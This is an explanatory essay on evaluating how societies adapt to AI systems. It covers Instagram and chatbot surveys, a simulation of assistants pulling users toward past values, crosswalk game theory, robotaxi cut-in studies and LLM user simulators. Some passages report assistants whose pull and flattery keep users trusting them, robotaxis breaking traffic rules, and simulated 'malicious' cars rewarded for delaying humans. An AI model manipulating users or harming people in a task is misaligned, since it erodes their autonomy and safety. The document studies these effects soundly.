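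Collective choice is a good standard when nearly everyone would choose the same thing, but Instagram users are divided. The average user would pay $6 for everyone to leave, but the median user would want to be paid $10, and only 46% put a negative value on the platform. Judged by the average, Instagram leaves its users worse off, yet a majority would vote to keep it. The average also gives more weight to people who can easily spare the money. People's answers depend on the length and scope of the choice too. Among TikTok users, 60% would pay for four weeks without it on campus, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it.

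In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (2025), Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues found a similar conflict over AI in schools. They asked 993 American parents of teenagers how much they would pay for a three-month premium chatbot subscription, worth $60, for their child's education. The average offer rose by more than 60% as the share of other teenagers using AI went from 20% to 80%. Yet 44% of the parents would have preferred that no student be allowed to use AI. Another group of parents also read about an experiment in which students who had learned with AI scored nearly 20% lower when tested without it. In this group, 57% preferred a ban, but the parents offered about as much for the subscription as the first group.

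A short piece of information turned a minority for a ban into a majority, and the teenagers had no say. Any collective choice raises the question of who should be included in making it. Leonia closed its roads to outsiders on behalf of its residents, but the commuters Waze had sent there had no vote.

### Measures that do not depend on wishes

An evaluator can avoid these difficulties by counting something other than preferences, such as injuries. If drivers come to like yielding less often but more pedestrians get hurt, an injury count shows the harm even if the drivers are content. It also includes people who never chose to share the road with AI cars.

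Skill is less straightforward. In the experiment that the parents read about, which Bastani and colleagues ran with nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students, maths scores fell by 17%. Whether this makes the students worse off depends partly on how often they will need to do maths without AI. Hardly anyone regrets that most adults can no longer work out square roots by hand, but a radiologist who can't catch the AI's mistakes is a danger to patients. Income matters to almost everyone, but a rise in income may come with longer hours or work that people dislike, so even if the measurements are objective, someone has to decide what is worth measuring.

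### A model of values in a changing society

Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, apply an outside measure to values themselves. Each simulated user has values V, represented as a point in a space of 60 dimensions, and a personal assistant with a model M of those values. The environment E is the set of values that would serve the user best under current conditions. In every round,

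M(t+1) = (1 − λ) M(t) + λ V(t)

V(t+1) = V(t) + α (M(t) − V(t)) + w (E(t) − V(t)) + social influence + random exploration

λ is how fast the assistant updates its picture of the user, w is how fast people learn from experience, and α is how strongly the assistant pulls on the user. The paper calls α "alignment strength", reasoning that people trust an assistant that reflects their values and let it influence them. M is an average of what the user valued in the past, so the assistant always pulls the user towards their past values.

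The environment changes through slow drift or sudden shocks. A user's welfare falls with distance from E, as exp(−β × distance²). Users also delegate some tasks to the assistant, which carries them out according to M. The probability that they delegate is exp(−γ × distance²), where the distance is between V and M. Users therefore trust an assistant that agrees with them, even if V and M are both far from E. Tomašev and colleagues call this a *trust trap*.

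If E moves at a steady speed v, users end up trailing it by v(1 + α/λ)/w, and the assistant trails its user by v/λ. The table applies the equations to the paper's default settings (λ = 0.1, w = 0.05) and a speed of 0.002 per round. The last column covers a single sudden shift in E.

| Pull of the assistant (α) | User behind E | Assistant behind user | Rounds until the user makes up half of a sudden shift |
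|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 80 |

A strong pull leaves users six times as far behind as no pull, but the gap between them and their assistants stays the same. Users decide whether to trust the assistant from that gap alone, so in every row they would use it more than 99% of the time. Flattery would make even this gap harder to notice.

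The paper's simulations are consistent with this. After an extreme shock, a population with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, while people in one with α = 0.5 remained far from E and kept using their assistants. Tomašev and colleagues describe the second group as trapped, but also prove that the effects of a shock always fade eventually. These people therefore adapt very slowly after a single shock, and they never catch up under continuing drift.

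For steady drift, the paper proves that a stronger pull always lowers welfare, so no fixed α above zero is best. This follows almost directly from the set-up, since the assistant can only pull users towards values they have already held, whereas a real assistant might also tell them something new about the world. The model also keeps the pull the same if people stop using the assistant, so it doesn't show whether distrust would free them from it. Faster updating, with λ = 0.5 instead of 0.1, shrinks the lag in the last row of the table from 0.24 to 0.08.

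Tomašev and colleagues also let the environment respond to what people value, as laws and institutions do. If institutions follow the average user as fast as people learn from experience, society changes half as fast as outside forces alone would make it change, even without any pull from assistants. With α = 0.1 it changes a third as fast, and with α = 0.5 a seventh as fast. They call this *double stagnation*, because users hold back institutions as well as themselves.

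Another extension gives two groups different optimal values, +1 and −1. Strong social ties between the groups draw both towards zero, which serves neither well. A developer's fixed values can also draw both groups towards zero, even without social ties. If the developer's values are at zero and pull on the assistant's model as strongly as the user's do, then with α = 0.1 each group settles halfway between its optimum and zero.

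As a remedy, the paper proposes *adaptive alignment*, which weakens the pull when users are far from E and restores it once they have caught up. While the pull is weak, the assistant should also update faster. Otherwise its model stays near the old values and pulls users back toward them when its influence returns.

### If there is no optimal set of values

The paper's conclusions about welfare assume that E is the right state for people to move towards. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be, giving the erosion of human-rights protections as an example. If E drifts towards indifference to such rights because indifferent people fare better, the equations stay the same, and people with strongly pulling assistants still trail six times as far behind. But the assistants are then slowing the spread of indifference, and the people who score as badly adapted in the model may be the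 ones worth imitating.

Someone who rejects the idea of optimal values can still accept that an assistant that pulls people towards their own past values slows their adaptation to new conditions. Whether slower adaptation is worse depends on the standard used to judge it. People would usually favour the delay by their original preferences, but by their later preferences they might approve of wherever they ended up. A population choosing together might want some values to change quickly and others hardly at all.

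Adaptive alignment also looks less attractive without an agreed E. To decide when to loosen its hold, the assistant needs an estimate of which values are right for the times, and in practice its developer would have to supply one. In the version where institutions follow people, E is no longer an outside measure. People and institutions that have adapted to each other fit together well, but this does not make the result good.

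### What an evaluator has to state

An evaluator who calls a settled state worse should first say what it is worse than. This could be the state before the release or the state people would be in now without the system, and the two differ if society was changing anyway. The evaluator also has to name the standard for comparing them and, if it rests on preferences, say when people were asked and what they knew. The comparison also depends on the period it covers. Clickbait, an example from Carroll and colleagues, raises engagement today but erodes users' trust in later recommendations.

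The evaluator must then say whose gains and losses count and how to add them up. Non-users of TikTok would pay almost three times as much as users for everyone to leave, and including them raises the average loss from $24 to $43. An average can also miss a loss completely. When two groups with optimal values of +1 and −1 both move to zero, the population average stays the same, although both groups are worse off by the model's measure. In hiring, one applicant's gain may be another's loss, so the evaluator should report each group's results next to the total.

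A complete statement about Instagram might compare the app as it was in 2023 with four weeks without it for all participating students at an American college, as valued by students willing to take part. By that standard, Instagram left its average user $6 worse off and the average non-user $39 worse off. It made 46% of users worse off, though the median user was $10 better off. A reader who thinks the median matters more than the average, or that students should not decide this for each other, can reject the verdict and still use the numbers.

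## Predicting the outcome with game theory, and the test on the roads

Once an evaluator has said what would make one settled state better than another, somebody still has to forecast which one people will reach. Game theory is a cheap way to try, because it needs no records of people using the new system. The forecaster writes down what everyone involved wants and works out where their choices lead:

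1. List the players and what each of them can do.
2. Put a number on what each player gains or loses from every combination of actions. These numbers are the *payoffs*.
3. State what each player knows when choosing.
4. Find each player's best response to whatever the others might do.
5. Look for the equilibria, where all these best responses fit together.

Self-driving cars offer a good test of the method. Adam Millard-Ball of the University of California, Santa Cruz, published a forecast of this kind in 2016, years before driverless taxis (*robotaxis*) became common in several American cities. Other road users have since had time to adapt to them.

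### A game of chicken at the crosswalk

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and whoever swerves loses. Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that pedestrians and drivers play a similar game wherever there is no traffic light. Each wants to go first but would rather give way than collide. This table shows invented payoffs, with the pedestrian's listed first and the driver's second.

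| | Car yields | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | 1, 0 | −1,000, −100 |
| Pedestrian waits | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

The game has two equilibria in which each side's action is certain. In one, the pedestrian crosses and the car yields. In the other, the pedestrian waits and the car keeps going. Millard-Ball observes that on most streets pedestrians wait even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose and the driver might be drunk or looking at a phone.

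Suppose a car fails to yield with probability p when a pedestrian steps out. Crossing is worth (1 − p) × 1 − p × 1,000, or 1 − 1,001p, while waiting is worth 0. The pedestrian's best response is to cross if p is below about 0.001. If human drivers fail to yield 1% of the time, crossing is worth about −9, so the pedestrian waits.

Suppose self-driving cars that always yield replace some of the traffic. If pedestrians cannot tell which cars these are, they can only go by the average over all traffic. With a share s of self-driving cars, the chance that the next car fails to yield is 0.01 × (1 − s), which falls below 0.001 only when s exceeds 90%. Up to that point nobody crosses, so a trial with a small share of self-driving cars would show no change. If pedestrians can recognise the self-driving cars, they start stepping out in front of them at once and keep waiting for the others. According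 to The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell*, Millard-Ball himself cautioned that people who are unsure who or what is driving may wait until they know that the car has seen them.

When 91% of cars are self-driving, just above the threshold, and nobody can recognise them, crossing is slightly better than waiting, so everyone crosses. In 100,000 crossings, human drivers would hit about 90 people, whereas nobody was hit while everyone waited. Because the self-driving cars would hit nobody, a static evaluation would find nothing wrong with them. The calculation assumes that human drivers don't become more attentive when people regularly step into the road, though in reality they probably would.

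Millard-Ball expects self-driving cars to be slow in dense city centres, because people would cross at will and cyclists would ride in front of them. Some trips would then shift to walking and cycling. UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* reports that he also expects this slowness to hold back sales. Owners would change how they use their cars too. In another of his examples, 70,000 people leave the Super Bowl, and each tells their car to creep around the block until they reach the kerb. This suits each owner, but together they cause gridlock.

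### People who change what a classifier sees

The same method works when people alter the information an algorithm uses to judge them. Moritz Hardt and three colleagues called this *strategic classification* in 2016. The developer commits to a decision rule first, like the maker of a car that always yields. People then learn the rule and change their measured features if the better decision is worth the effort or money it takes.

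Suppose a bank lends to everyone with a score of at least 60. A loan is worth 10 to each applicant, and applicants can raise their score by one point at a cost of 1, without becoming any more likely to repay. Everyone whose honest score, before any such increase, is above 50 will then get a loan. A bank that foresees this sets the cutoff at 70. Applicants with honest scores between 60 and 70 pay to reach it, those below 60 find it too expensive, and the bank lends to exactly the people it wanted.

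The bank's decisions are as accurate as if nobody had cheated, but an applicant with an honest score of 61 has spent 9 to get a loan worth 10. An evaluator who measured only the bank's accuracy would miss this loss. The forecast also depends on whether the applicants' effort actually makes them better borrowers. If they raised their scores by paying off debts, it might, and the bank should then welcome the change.

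### Cutting in front of a robotaxi

Drivers changing lanes face a choice much like the pedestrian's. If they pull in close ahead of another car, they avoid waiting for a larger gap but risk a crash if that car does not slow down. If robotaxis brake more reliably than people, the game predicts that drivers will accept smaller gaps in front of a robotaxi.

In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) looked for this in recordings published by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Waymo's cars record their own movements and those of the traffic around them. In 25,906 scenes of about nine seconds each, the researchers found 706 cases in which a human driver cut in front of the Waymo car and 3,172 in which one cut in front of another human driver. They measured the distance between the two cars' bumpers at the moment the car cutting in entered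 the lane.

The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo and 9.57 metres in front of human drivers. The difference is statistically clear but modest compared with the spread of the data. If we picked one case of each kind at random, the gap in front of the Waymo would be smaller about 57% of the time.

| Gap when the car enters the lane | In front of the Waymo | In front of a human driver |
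|---|---|---|
| Under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| 5 to 10 m | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| 10 m or more | 32.0% | 48.2% |

Alhuraish and colleagues discuss two explanations. Drivers may deliberately exploit a car that they know will yield. Or they may have come to trust its smooth braking without thinking about it, and accept a smaller gap because the risk really is lower. In the game, both are best responses to a car that brakes reliably, but they differ in who is made worse off. If the trust is accurate, a smaller gap need not mean more danger, and the robotaxi's passengers lose only a little time. The Waymo typically slowed by 2.4 km/h in the two seconds after a cut-in, compared with 1.4 km/h for human drivers.

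The traffic may also have differed. Drivers who cut in front of the Waymo were going faster, at a median of 51.7 km/h compared with 37.7 km/h. The researchers repeated the comparison using only cases where the car behind was going 40 to 65 km/h. The gaps were still 7.51 and 9.25 metres, so traffic speed cannot explain the whole difference.

This check leaves out how much faster the cutting driver was than the car behind. The median difference was 6.9 km/h in front of the Waymo and 3.8 km/h in front of human drivers. Alhuraish and colleagues define the difference as the cutting car's speed minus the other car's, so a positive figure means the cutting car is pulling away. A driver who is pulling away can safely accept a smaller gap, whoever is driving behind. The paper nevertheless treats the larger figure as a sign that drivers drive quickly toward the robotaxi, expecting it to make room.

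The very short gaps don't fit simple exploitation either. If drivers took any gap a robotaxi allowed, gaps under 5 metres should be more common in front of it than in the comparison group, but they are rarer. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that the Waymo's braking stops such gaps from lasting. Another possibility is that the comparison group contains more slow city traffic, where cars are always close together.

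The researchers acknowledge that they could not observe what drivers intended, that the human-driven cars were up to 75 metres away from the Waymo and perhaps in different traffic, and that the data come from only a few American cities. They also note that a Waymo leaves a larger gap behind the car ahead, which may itself make room for these manoeuvres. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the difference comes from drivers' attitude to robotaxis.

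The study also compares two kinds of car during a single period and does not follow drivers over time. If people were learning to take advantage of robotaxis, the difference between the two should grow as they gained experience, and the paper reports no such trend. Waymo's researchers first described the dataset in 2021, so it probably shows little about how people respond to the company's current cars.

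Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that self-driving cars allow at least two extra metres when somebody might cut in. That may be sensible for safety, but the figure is based on how people respond to current self-driving cars. Drivers might fill some of the new space too, just as Lucas argued that people change their behaviour when economic policy changes. Alhuraish and colleagues also ask whether self-driving cars should vary their behaviour a little to make them harder to exploit.

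### Experiments with drivers

An experiment can remove the differences in traffic. In *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022), 18 men drove their own cars along a quiet road in the Netherlands, where they repeatedly met the same Toyota Prius. In some runs the Prius had a fake sensor on its roof and a "Self-driving" sticker. But the same professional driver always drove it, as consistently as possible, so any consistent difference in participants' behaviour should come from what they believed about the car.

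Before each run, the participant sat in his car at the roadside while the Prius approached at 40 km/h. He lowered his hand at the last moment when he would still have pulled out in front of it. Participants accepted significantly smaller gaps when the Prius looked self-driving. They also left less space when they moved back into the lane after overtaking it. Their following distance did not differ significantly.

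This pattern fits the game well. Drivers who pull out in front of another car rely on it to brake, so they gain much more from its reliability and caution than drivers who follow it and have to brake themselves. But Soni and colleagues point out that earlier studies did find people following self-driving cars more closely, and that their own positioning equipment was not very accurate.

Before the last three runs with the "self-driving" car, the researchers told about half the participants that it avoided risks and could predict what others would do. Their average gap then fell from 8.8 to 7.6 seconds, or by about 14 metres at that speed. The others read that the car sometimes failed to detect its surroundings, and their gap hardly changed. They may have felt safe because they could see a person at the wheel. What people have heard about a system can change their best response even if the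 system stays the same. But the groups had only nine and eight members, and the experiment measured what people said they would do, since nobody actually pulled out in front of the Prius.

A later simulator study varied both the cars' driving style and whether participants could recognise them as self-driving. According to *Driving simulator dataset on human driven vehicles' gap acceptance*, which describes the published data, the researchers randomly assigned participants to meet defensive, aggressive or mixed self-driving cars. Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah (2022), in *How do the recognizability and driving styles of automated vehicles affect human drivers…?*, found that people left larger gaps in front of aggressive cars that they could recognise. Reddy (2025), in *Human Driving Behavior when Interacting with Automated Vehicles*, gives the full pattern:

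| | Self-driving cars more defensive | Self-driving cars less defensive |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers can recognise them | smaller gaps | larger gaps |
| Drivers cannot recognise them | larger gaps | smaller gaps |

The first row is what the game predicts, since people take more room from a car that they expect to give way. The game doesn't explain the second row, but Reddy suggests that drivers who take the cars for ordinary traffic imitate them, which is how people often pick up a norm. Cautious cars could therefore make other drivers more considerate if nobody recognised them, but less considerate if everybody did. These effects can matter for planning, since ignoring them in the thesis's traffic simulation led to large errors in the predicted delay at a junction.

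In *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026) tried to measure people's responses without assuming that those responses are optimal. They used data from 50 New York drivers who wore virtual-reality headsets and met three kinds of self-driving car at a junction with yield signs. One kind always yielded, one never did, and one imitated how human drivers behave towards each other. The researchers used the positions of both cars over three seconds to estimate how hard the person would brake or accelerate half a second later. They call this a *response map*.

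The maps differed between the three kinds of car. When it was unclear who had the right of way, people accelerated earlier towards the car that always yielded and held back for the other two. The paper's counts of who crossed first fit this pattern. When the self-driving car had the right of way, the human driver still went first in 72% of encounters with the car that always yielded, 45% with the imitating car and 4% with the car that never yielded.

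Part of this difference follows from the design, because a car that stops and waits encourages people to go first. The response maps cover only reactions within a few seconds, so they do not show whether people would learn over months to count on such cars to give way. But they suggest that a car that gives way more than human drivers do will lose its turn more often, even when it has priority.

### Waymo changes its driving style

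The crosswalk game holds the car's policy fixed. But in an induced equilibrium, the developer must have no reason to change the system either, and Waymo did change its cars.

In June 2025 David Margines, a director of product management at Waymo, confirmed to the San Francisco Chronicle that the cars had become more assertive. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) reports that engineers had been trying out more humanlike behaviour to get passengers to their destinations sooner. Waymo had expected this to make the cars somewhat less safe or law-abiding, but Margines said the company had found no such trade-off, according to Highways News' *Driverless taxis “beginning to react like humans” in San Francisco*. He argued that an assertive car is more predictable because it does what people expect other drivers to do.

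In December, Waymo's Chris Ludwick told the Wall Street Journal that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive" (Bindley, 2025, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*). He said this was necessary to expand the service in San Francisco, and that overly passive cars disrupt traffic. For example, a Waymo stuck behind a stopped delivery truck will now cross a double yellow line to get around it, as a human driver would.

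Other changes were less welcome. Police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn, and another Waymo startled a man in San Francisco by accelerating as soon as he had walked past its front. Ludwick would not discuss particular incidents. In a radio interview published by WRVO (2025), Bindley said Waymo had been clear that it did not intend its cars to break rules. The company also reported that its cars have 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers do.

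Waymo says it made its cars tougher because they were passive and this affected traffic. That only partly supports the idea that the change was the next move in Millard-Ball's game, with people exploiting the polite cars until Waymo responded. Passive cars can affect traffic even if nobody takes advantage of them. At a four-way stop, for example, a car that keeps waving others through can confuse drivers who are trying to take turns. Broaddus and colleagues mention a known problem of this kind, in which self-driving cars fail to go after another driver has yielded to them.

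Assertiveness can also work without making the car more willing to hit anyone, because some doubt about what the car will do may be enough to make pedestrians wait. With the invented payoffs, a pedestrian waits if they think there is even a 0.2% chance that the car will keep going. But if the car still brakes for everyone who steps out, people who discover this can go back to crossing in front of it.

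There is little direct evidence of how others responded to the new style. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos* describes a driver who goes first at stop signs, even out of turn, because she knows the Waymo will stop. The article also quotes people online who think Waymos have become more aggressive. In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), a study based on user interviews, one passenger describes how another car may cut in while a robotaxi hesitates, leaving it unable to move. These accounts show that some people do what the game predicts, but not how many, or whether the number has changed since Waymo's update.

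Crash reports do not show whether people have adapted to robotaxis either. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026. In 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in half of those 48 the Waymo was standing at a stop sign or traffic light. Cutting in would more obviously cause other kinds of crash, because it puts the driver ahead of the robotaxi. To tell whether people had adapted, we would also need to know how common such crashes were before, per mile driven in similar traffic.

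A better test would compare recordings from the same streets before and after the update. If drivers had been exploiting cautious robotaxis, the gaps in front of the robotaxis should have grown afterwards, while those in front of human drivers stayed about the same. Waymo updates its software regularly, so the researchers would have to know which version each car was running.

### Where game models fail

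A game model can be wrong because the forecaster guessed the payoffs. The crosswalk forecast depends heavily on how bad a collision is compared with the benefit of crossing now. The last column of this table is again for the case where human drivers fail to yield 1% of the time and nobody can recognise the self-driving cars.

| Cost of a collision, if crossing now is worth 1 | Highest risk a pedestrian accepts | Share of self-driving cars at which crossing starts |
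|---|---|---|
| 200 | about 0.5% | about 50% |
| 1,000 | about 0.1% | about 90% |
| 10,000 | about 0.01% | about 99% |

Pedestrians differ in how rushed they are and how much they fear a collision. Some would start crossing long before others, so a city might see a gradual change instead of a sudden one. Di and Shi (2020), in *A Survey on Autonomous Vehicle Control in the Era of Mixed-Autonomy*, also note that academic researchers have to make assumptions about how self-driving cars behave because companies are unwilling to reveal how they program them. Response maps avoid the need to guess payoffs, but only for driving styles already tested on people.

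Even with the right payoffs, the game may have several equilibria. When both the pedestrian and the driver are human, cars yielding and pedestrians waiting are both equilibria, and local custom decides which one a city ends up in. A car that always yields removes the ambiguity, since crossing is the only best response to it. A car that imitates local drivers brings the ambiguity back, and the result may depend on which custom its training data came from.

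People may also take a long time to reach an equilibrium. To be 95% sure from experience alone that a car fails to yield less than once in 1,000 times, a pedestrian would have to see about 3,000 cars yield without a failure, which would take about two years of stepping out in front of four robotaxis a day. A pedestrian who always waits would learn almost nothing, because the cars would never have to yield to them. Waymo's cars were making about 400,000 trips a week in early 2026, as Broaddus and colleagues report, so a population can gather this experience much faster than one person. But people have to hear about each other's experiences, and videos and news stories are not a representative sample of them.

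If the developer changes the car in the meantime, people may respond to a version that no longer exists. The Austin driver's habit is fairly safe if every Waymo waits for her. If a later version goes when its turn comes, both cars may enter the junction and have to brake. This risk arises while people are still learning, so an analysis that covers only the old and new equilibria would leave it out.

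Cities can also change the payoffs. In the example, stepping out in front of a car that always yields is worth 1. A 5% chance of a fine that hurts as much as losing 40 gives an expected penalty of 2, which exceeds that gain, so pedestrians wait again. Robotaxis' cameras could make such fines easier to impose. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem*, an opinion essay, argues that no Western city is likely to take that political risk. Virginia, Denver, California and New York City have decriminalised jaywalking since 2020. The essay presents social disapproval as a more promising deterrent, and suggests that a robotaxi could sound an alarm when somebody interferes with it.

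Officials have started to respond in smaller ways. The City of San Antonio's *Driverless Cars Have Come to San Antonio* asks drivers to give the cars space and not to cut them off. Bindley reported in late 2025 that California police could not yet ticket a driverless car, but that the law was about to change. Such tickets would give companies a reason to limit how assertive their cars become.

Street design can matter more than fines or manners. Millard-Ball describes two ways planners might react to pedestrians who cross at will. They could remove crosswalks, put up fences and step up enforcement to keep traffic moving, or they could give more of the centre to pedestrians and have cars drop people off at its edge. Pedestrians would have less freedom than today in a city that chose fences and more in one that chose pedestrian streets, even though the cars would be equally cautious in both.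 A forecaster can solve the game for each choice, but needs to know the city's politics to say which is likely.

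## Simulating how people will adapt

A forecaster who has solved the crosswalk game knows where its equilibria are, but not which one a city will reach or how long that will take. One way to find out is to play the process through on a computer. In an *agent-based model*, every person is a separate simulated individual, or *agent*, who acts, sees what happens and adjusts. To estimate an induced equilibrium this way, a forecaster would:

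1. Choose the simulated people, with a realistic mix of goals, habits and starting behaviour.
2. Give them a rule for learning from experience.
3. Release the AI system among them and let them respond.
4. Retrain the system on their behaviour, as its developer would, and continue until neither side changes or a pattern repeats.
5. Run the whole process again from many starting points.
6. Report which end states occur and how often.

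How often the simulation reaches each end state depends on where the runs start. Cars that copy whatever most drivers do can lead to two end states, in which people yield 80% or 20% of the time. If the runs start at yielding rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%, half of them end in each state. But if people currently yield between 70% and 90% of the time, only starting points in that range are relevant, and all of those runs end at 80%. A small number of runs can also miss a rare end state. Three runs have an 86% chance of missing one that occurs in 5% of runs, while 100 runs would almost certainly include it.

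### Equations, learners and language models

The simplest simulations describe a whole population with a few equations, like the formula for yielding or Google DeepMind's model of changing values. *Cross-Validation Equilibrium* (Spiegler and Waizmann, 2026) builds the training loop into such a model. Each player relies on a program that picks the predictive model with the lowest expected error on new data, and the program's training data come from behaviour that such programs have already guided. In the paper's example of a team deciding how hard to work, this can produce several equilibria. Equation models take little compute and are easy to check, but the modeller has to decide in advance how people respond.

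Other simulations reward each agent for a fixed outcome, such as a short trip, and let it learn by trial and error. The agents can then develop patterns that nobody programmed. But they still choose from a fixed list of actions, so simulated drivers given three routes can't respond in other ways, such as petitioning the town council.

Agents played by language models have no such list. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) introduced Concordia, a software library for building them. Each agent has a memory of past events in plain English. The language model chooses an action by answering three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person is the agent, and what would such a person do? A separate program called the Game Master decides what happens next and keeps track of quantities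 such as money or votes. It can also connect the agents to real apps, so an evaluator could put a working AI assistant among simulated users. In Leibo's example of assistants that book dozens of tables, an agent playing a restaurant owner might introduce a cancellation fee without being prompted to.

Concordia agents change their behaviour as their memories change, rather than by learning from rewards. The language model supplies the rest from what it has learned about people. This can be enough to reach an equilibrium that existing theory predicts. In *LLM-ABM for Transportation* (2025), 40 language-model commuters chose between two roads every day. On the first day they all took the road that is faster when empty, and the trip took 140 minutes. After six days of adjustment, 15 were on that road and 25 on the other, and both routes took 65 minutes. Simple algebra gives the same answer, so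 this is a weak test. Vezhnevets and colleagues likewise rank agreement with existing theory below a comparison with new data.

Chance can also shape what such agents learn. *AI-Driven Day-to-Day Route Choice* (2024) describes two agents that ran on the same model and made the same trip, but explored five routes in opposite orders. They settled on different favourites, although their remembered times for each route differed by no more than 1.5 minutes.

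### A third of the drivers switch to self-driving cars

*Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) uses learning agents to simulate traffic in a town before and after self-driving cars arrive. The 1,200 simulated drivers cross Csömör, Hungary, during the same busy hour every day, and each has a fixed trip with three possible routes.

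A human driver in the simulation remembers an expected time for each route. After a trip, the driver's new expectation is 80% of the old one plus 20% of the time the trip took. For example, someone who expected 5 minutes and needed 10 will expect 6 next time. Drivers usually choose the route they expect to be fastest, though some do so more consistently than others.

The simulation has three phases. For the first 1,000 days, all the drivers are human, and traffic settles. The researchers then replace 377 of the drivers with self-driving cars, which learn routes by trial and error for 3,000 days while the remaining humans stop learning. This phase represents the training a company might do before release. In the last 2,000 days, people and cars both learn.

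The researchers compared six behaviours by rewarding the cars for different things. The table compares average travel times in the final 100 days with those in the 100 days before the cars arrived.

| What the researchers reward | Self-driving cars | Human drivers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish: a short trip for the car itself | 4.6% shorter | 0.7% longer | 1.0% shorter |
| Competitive: a short trip for itself, long trips for humans | 4.6% shorter | 0.8% longer | 0.9% shorter |
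| Collaborative: short trips for itself and other self-driving cars | 4.3% shorter | 0.7% longer | 0.9% shorter |
| Social: short trips for itself and everyone | 4.2% shorter | 0.7% longer | 0.9% shorter |
| Altruistic: short trips for everyone on average | 23.1% longer | 0.3% shorter | 7.1% longer |
| Malicious: long trips for humans | 36.3% longer | 5.4% longer | 15.1% longer |

In the first four cases the cars crowd onto the best routes, and some human drivers move to worse ones. The average trip gets shorter, but people who still drive themselves take slightly longer. The difference for them is probably a matter of seconds, since the routes take 0.7 to 3.2 minutes without traffic. With three runs per behaviour, the differences among these four rows are too small to rank them.

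The altruistic cars probably did badly because they learned little about which of their choices helped. A single car hardly affects the average that determines its reward. Better-trained cars with the same goal might do much better, so it would be wrong to conclude from the table that considerate cars cause congestion.

Malicious cars delayed human drivers more once those drivers began to react, so a test that kept human behaviour fixed would have understated the harm. But the simulation's final phase represents 2,000 days of commuting, or about eight years of working days, and in that time nobody moves house, starts cycling or complains to local government.

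### How well language models stand in for people

Developers already use language models as simulated users. In τ-bench, a widely used test, an AI agent serves airline and retail customers played by a second language model. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers across all 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest.

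The simulated customers were easier to serve than people. They tended to give all their details at once, whereas people often waited to be asked. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages and people in 15%. When something went wrong, people were more likely to get angry, while GPT-4o more often tried another approach. The best simulator scored 76 out of 100 for resemblance to people, while separate groups of people scored 93 when compared with one another. The participants were paid to act out a customer's problem, so customers with their own money at stake might differ from the simulators even more.

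The choice of simulator can change the result by more than the difference between two competing agents. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) varied only the model playing the customer, and the agent's success rate on the 115 retail tasks ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a similar experiment with newer models and 375 tasks, *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) found that one agent's average score ranged from 0.64 to 0.80 across seven simulators.

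Seshadri and colleagues also recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the retail tasks. They chose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, based on how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. With American participants, the agent succeeded 31% of the time on tasks where it had always failed in simulation, and only 39% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three runs out of five. Chance explains part of these differences, since an agent that fails a task five times may succeed on the sixth.

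Because of how the researchers chose the 18 tasks, the agent's simulated success rate across them is 50%, not far from its 45% with American participants. Among those participants, the agent succeeded 51% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, a large difference that a simulation with one standard customer could not have revealed.

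A simulator can match people's decisions in one respect and miss them in another. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) had 40 people shop with Amazon's assistant Rufus, then had a simulated twin of each person repeat the task. The twins mostly agreed with their originals on whether to buy, but only about 2% of the pairs chose the same product. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in groups. Groups of LLM agents can cooperate about as much as human groups even though the individual agents behave differently from people. This may be acceptable to a forecaster who needs only a total, as long as the total does not depend on a few unusual people.

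### Exploitation and protest

Adaptation often depends on a few unusual people. Suppose that each of 100 users will quit an app once a certain number of others have quit. One user needs no others to quit first, the next needs one, the next needs two, and so on up to 99. The first user leaves, the second follows, and eventually everyone quits. If we replace them with 100 identical users who each wait for 50 others, which is about the average, nobody leaves. Nobody leaves either if each of the original users waits for one more person. A simulator can therefore miss a mass exit if its simulated users are too similar or slightly too patient.

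Exploitation can spread in the same way once somebody discovers that a robotaxi will always stop. If every simulated driver were considerate, none would discover this. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites reviews that found language-model agents drift towards an "average persona". In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, GPT-5.1 also gave higher scores than the human customers did for willingness to use the agent again. A forecaster who relied on such ratings would underestimate how many people will give up on a product.

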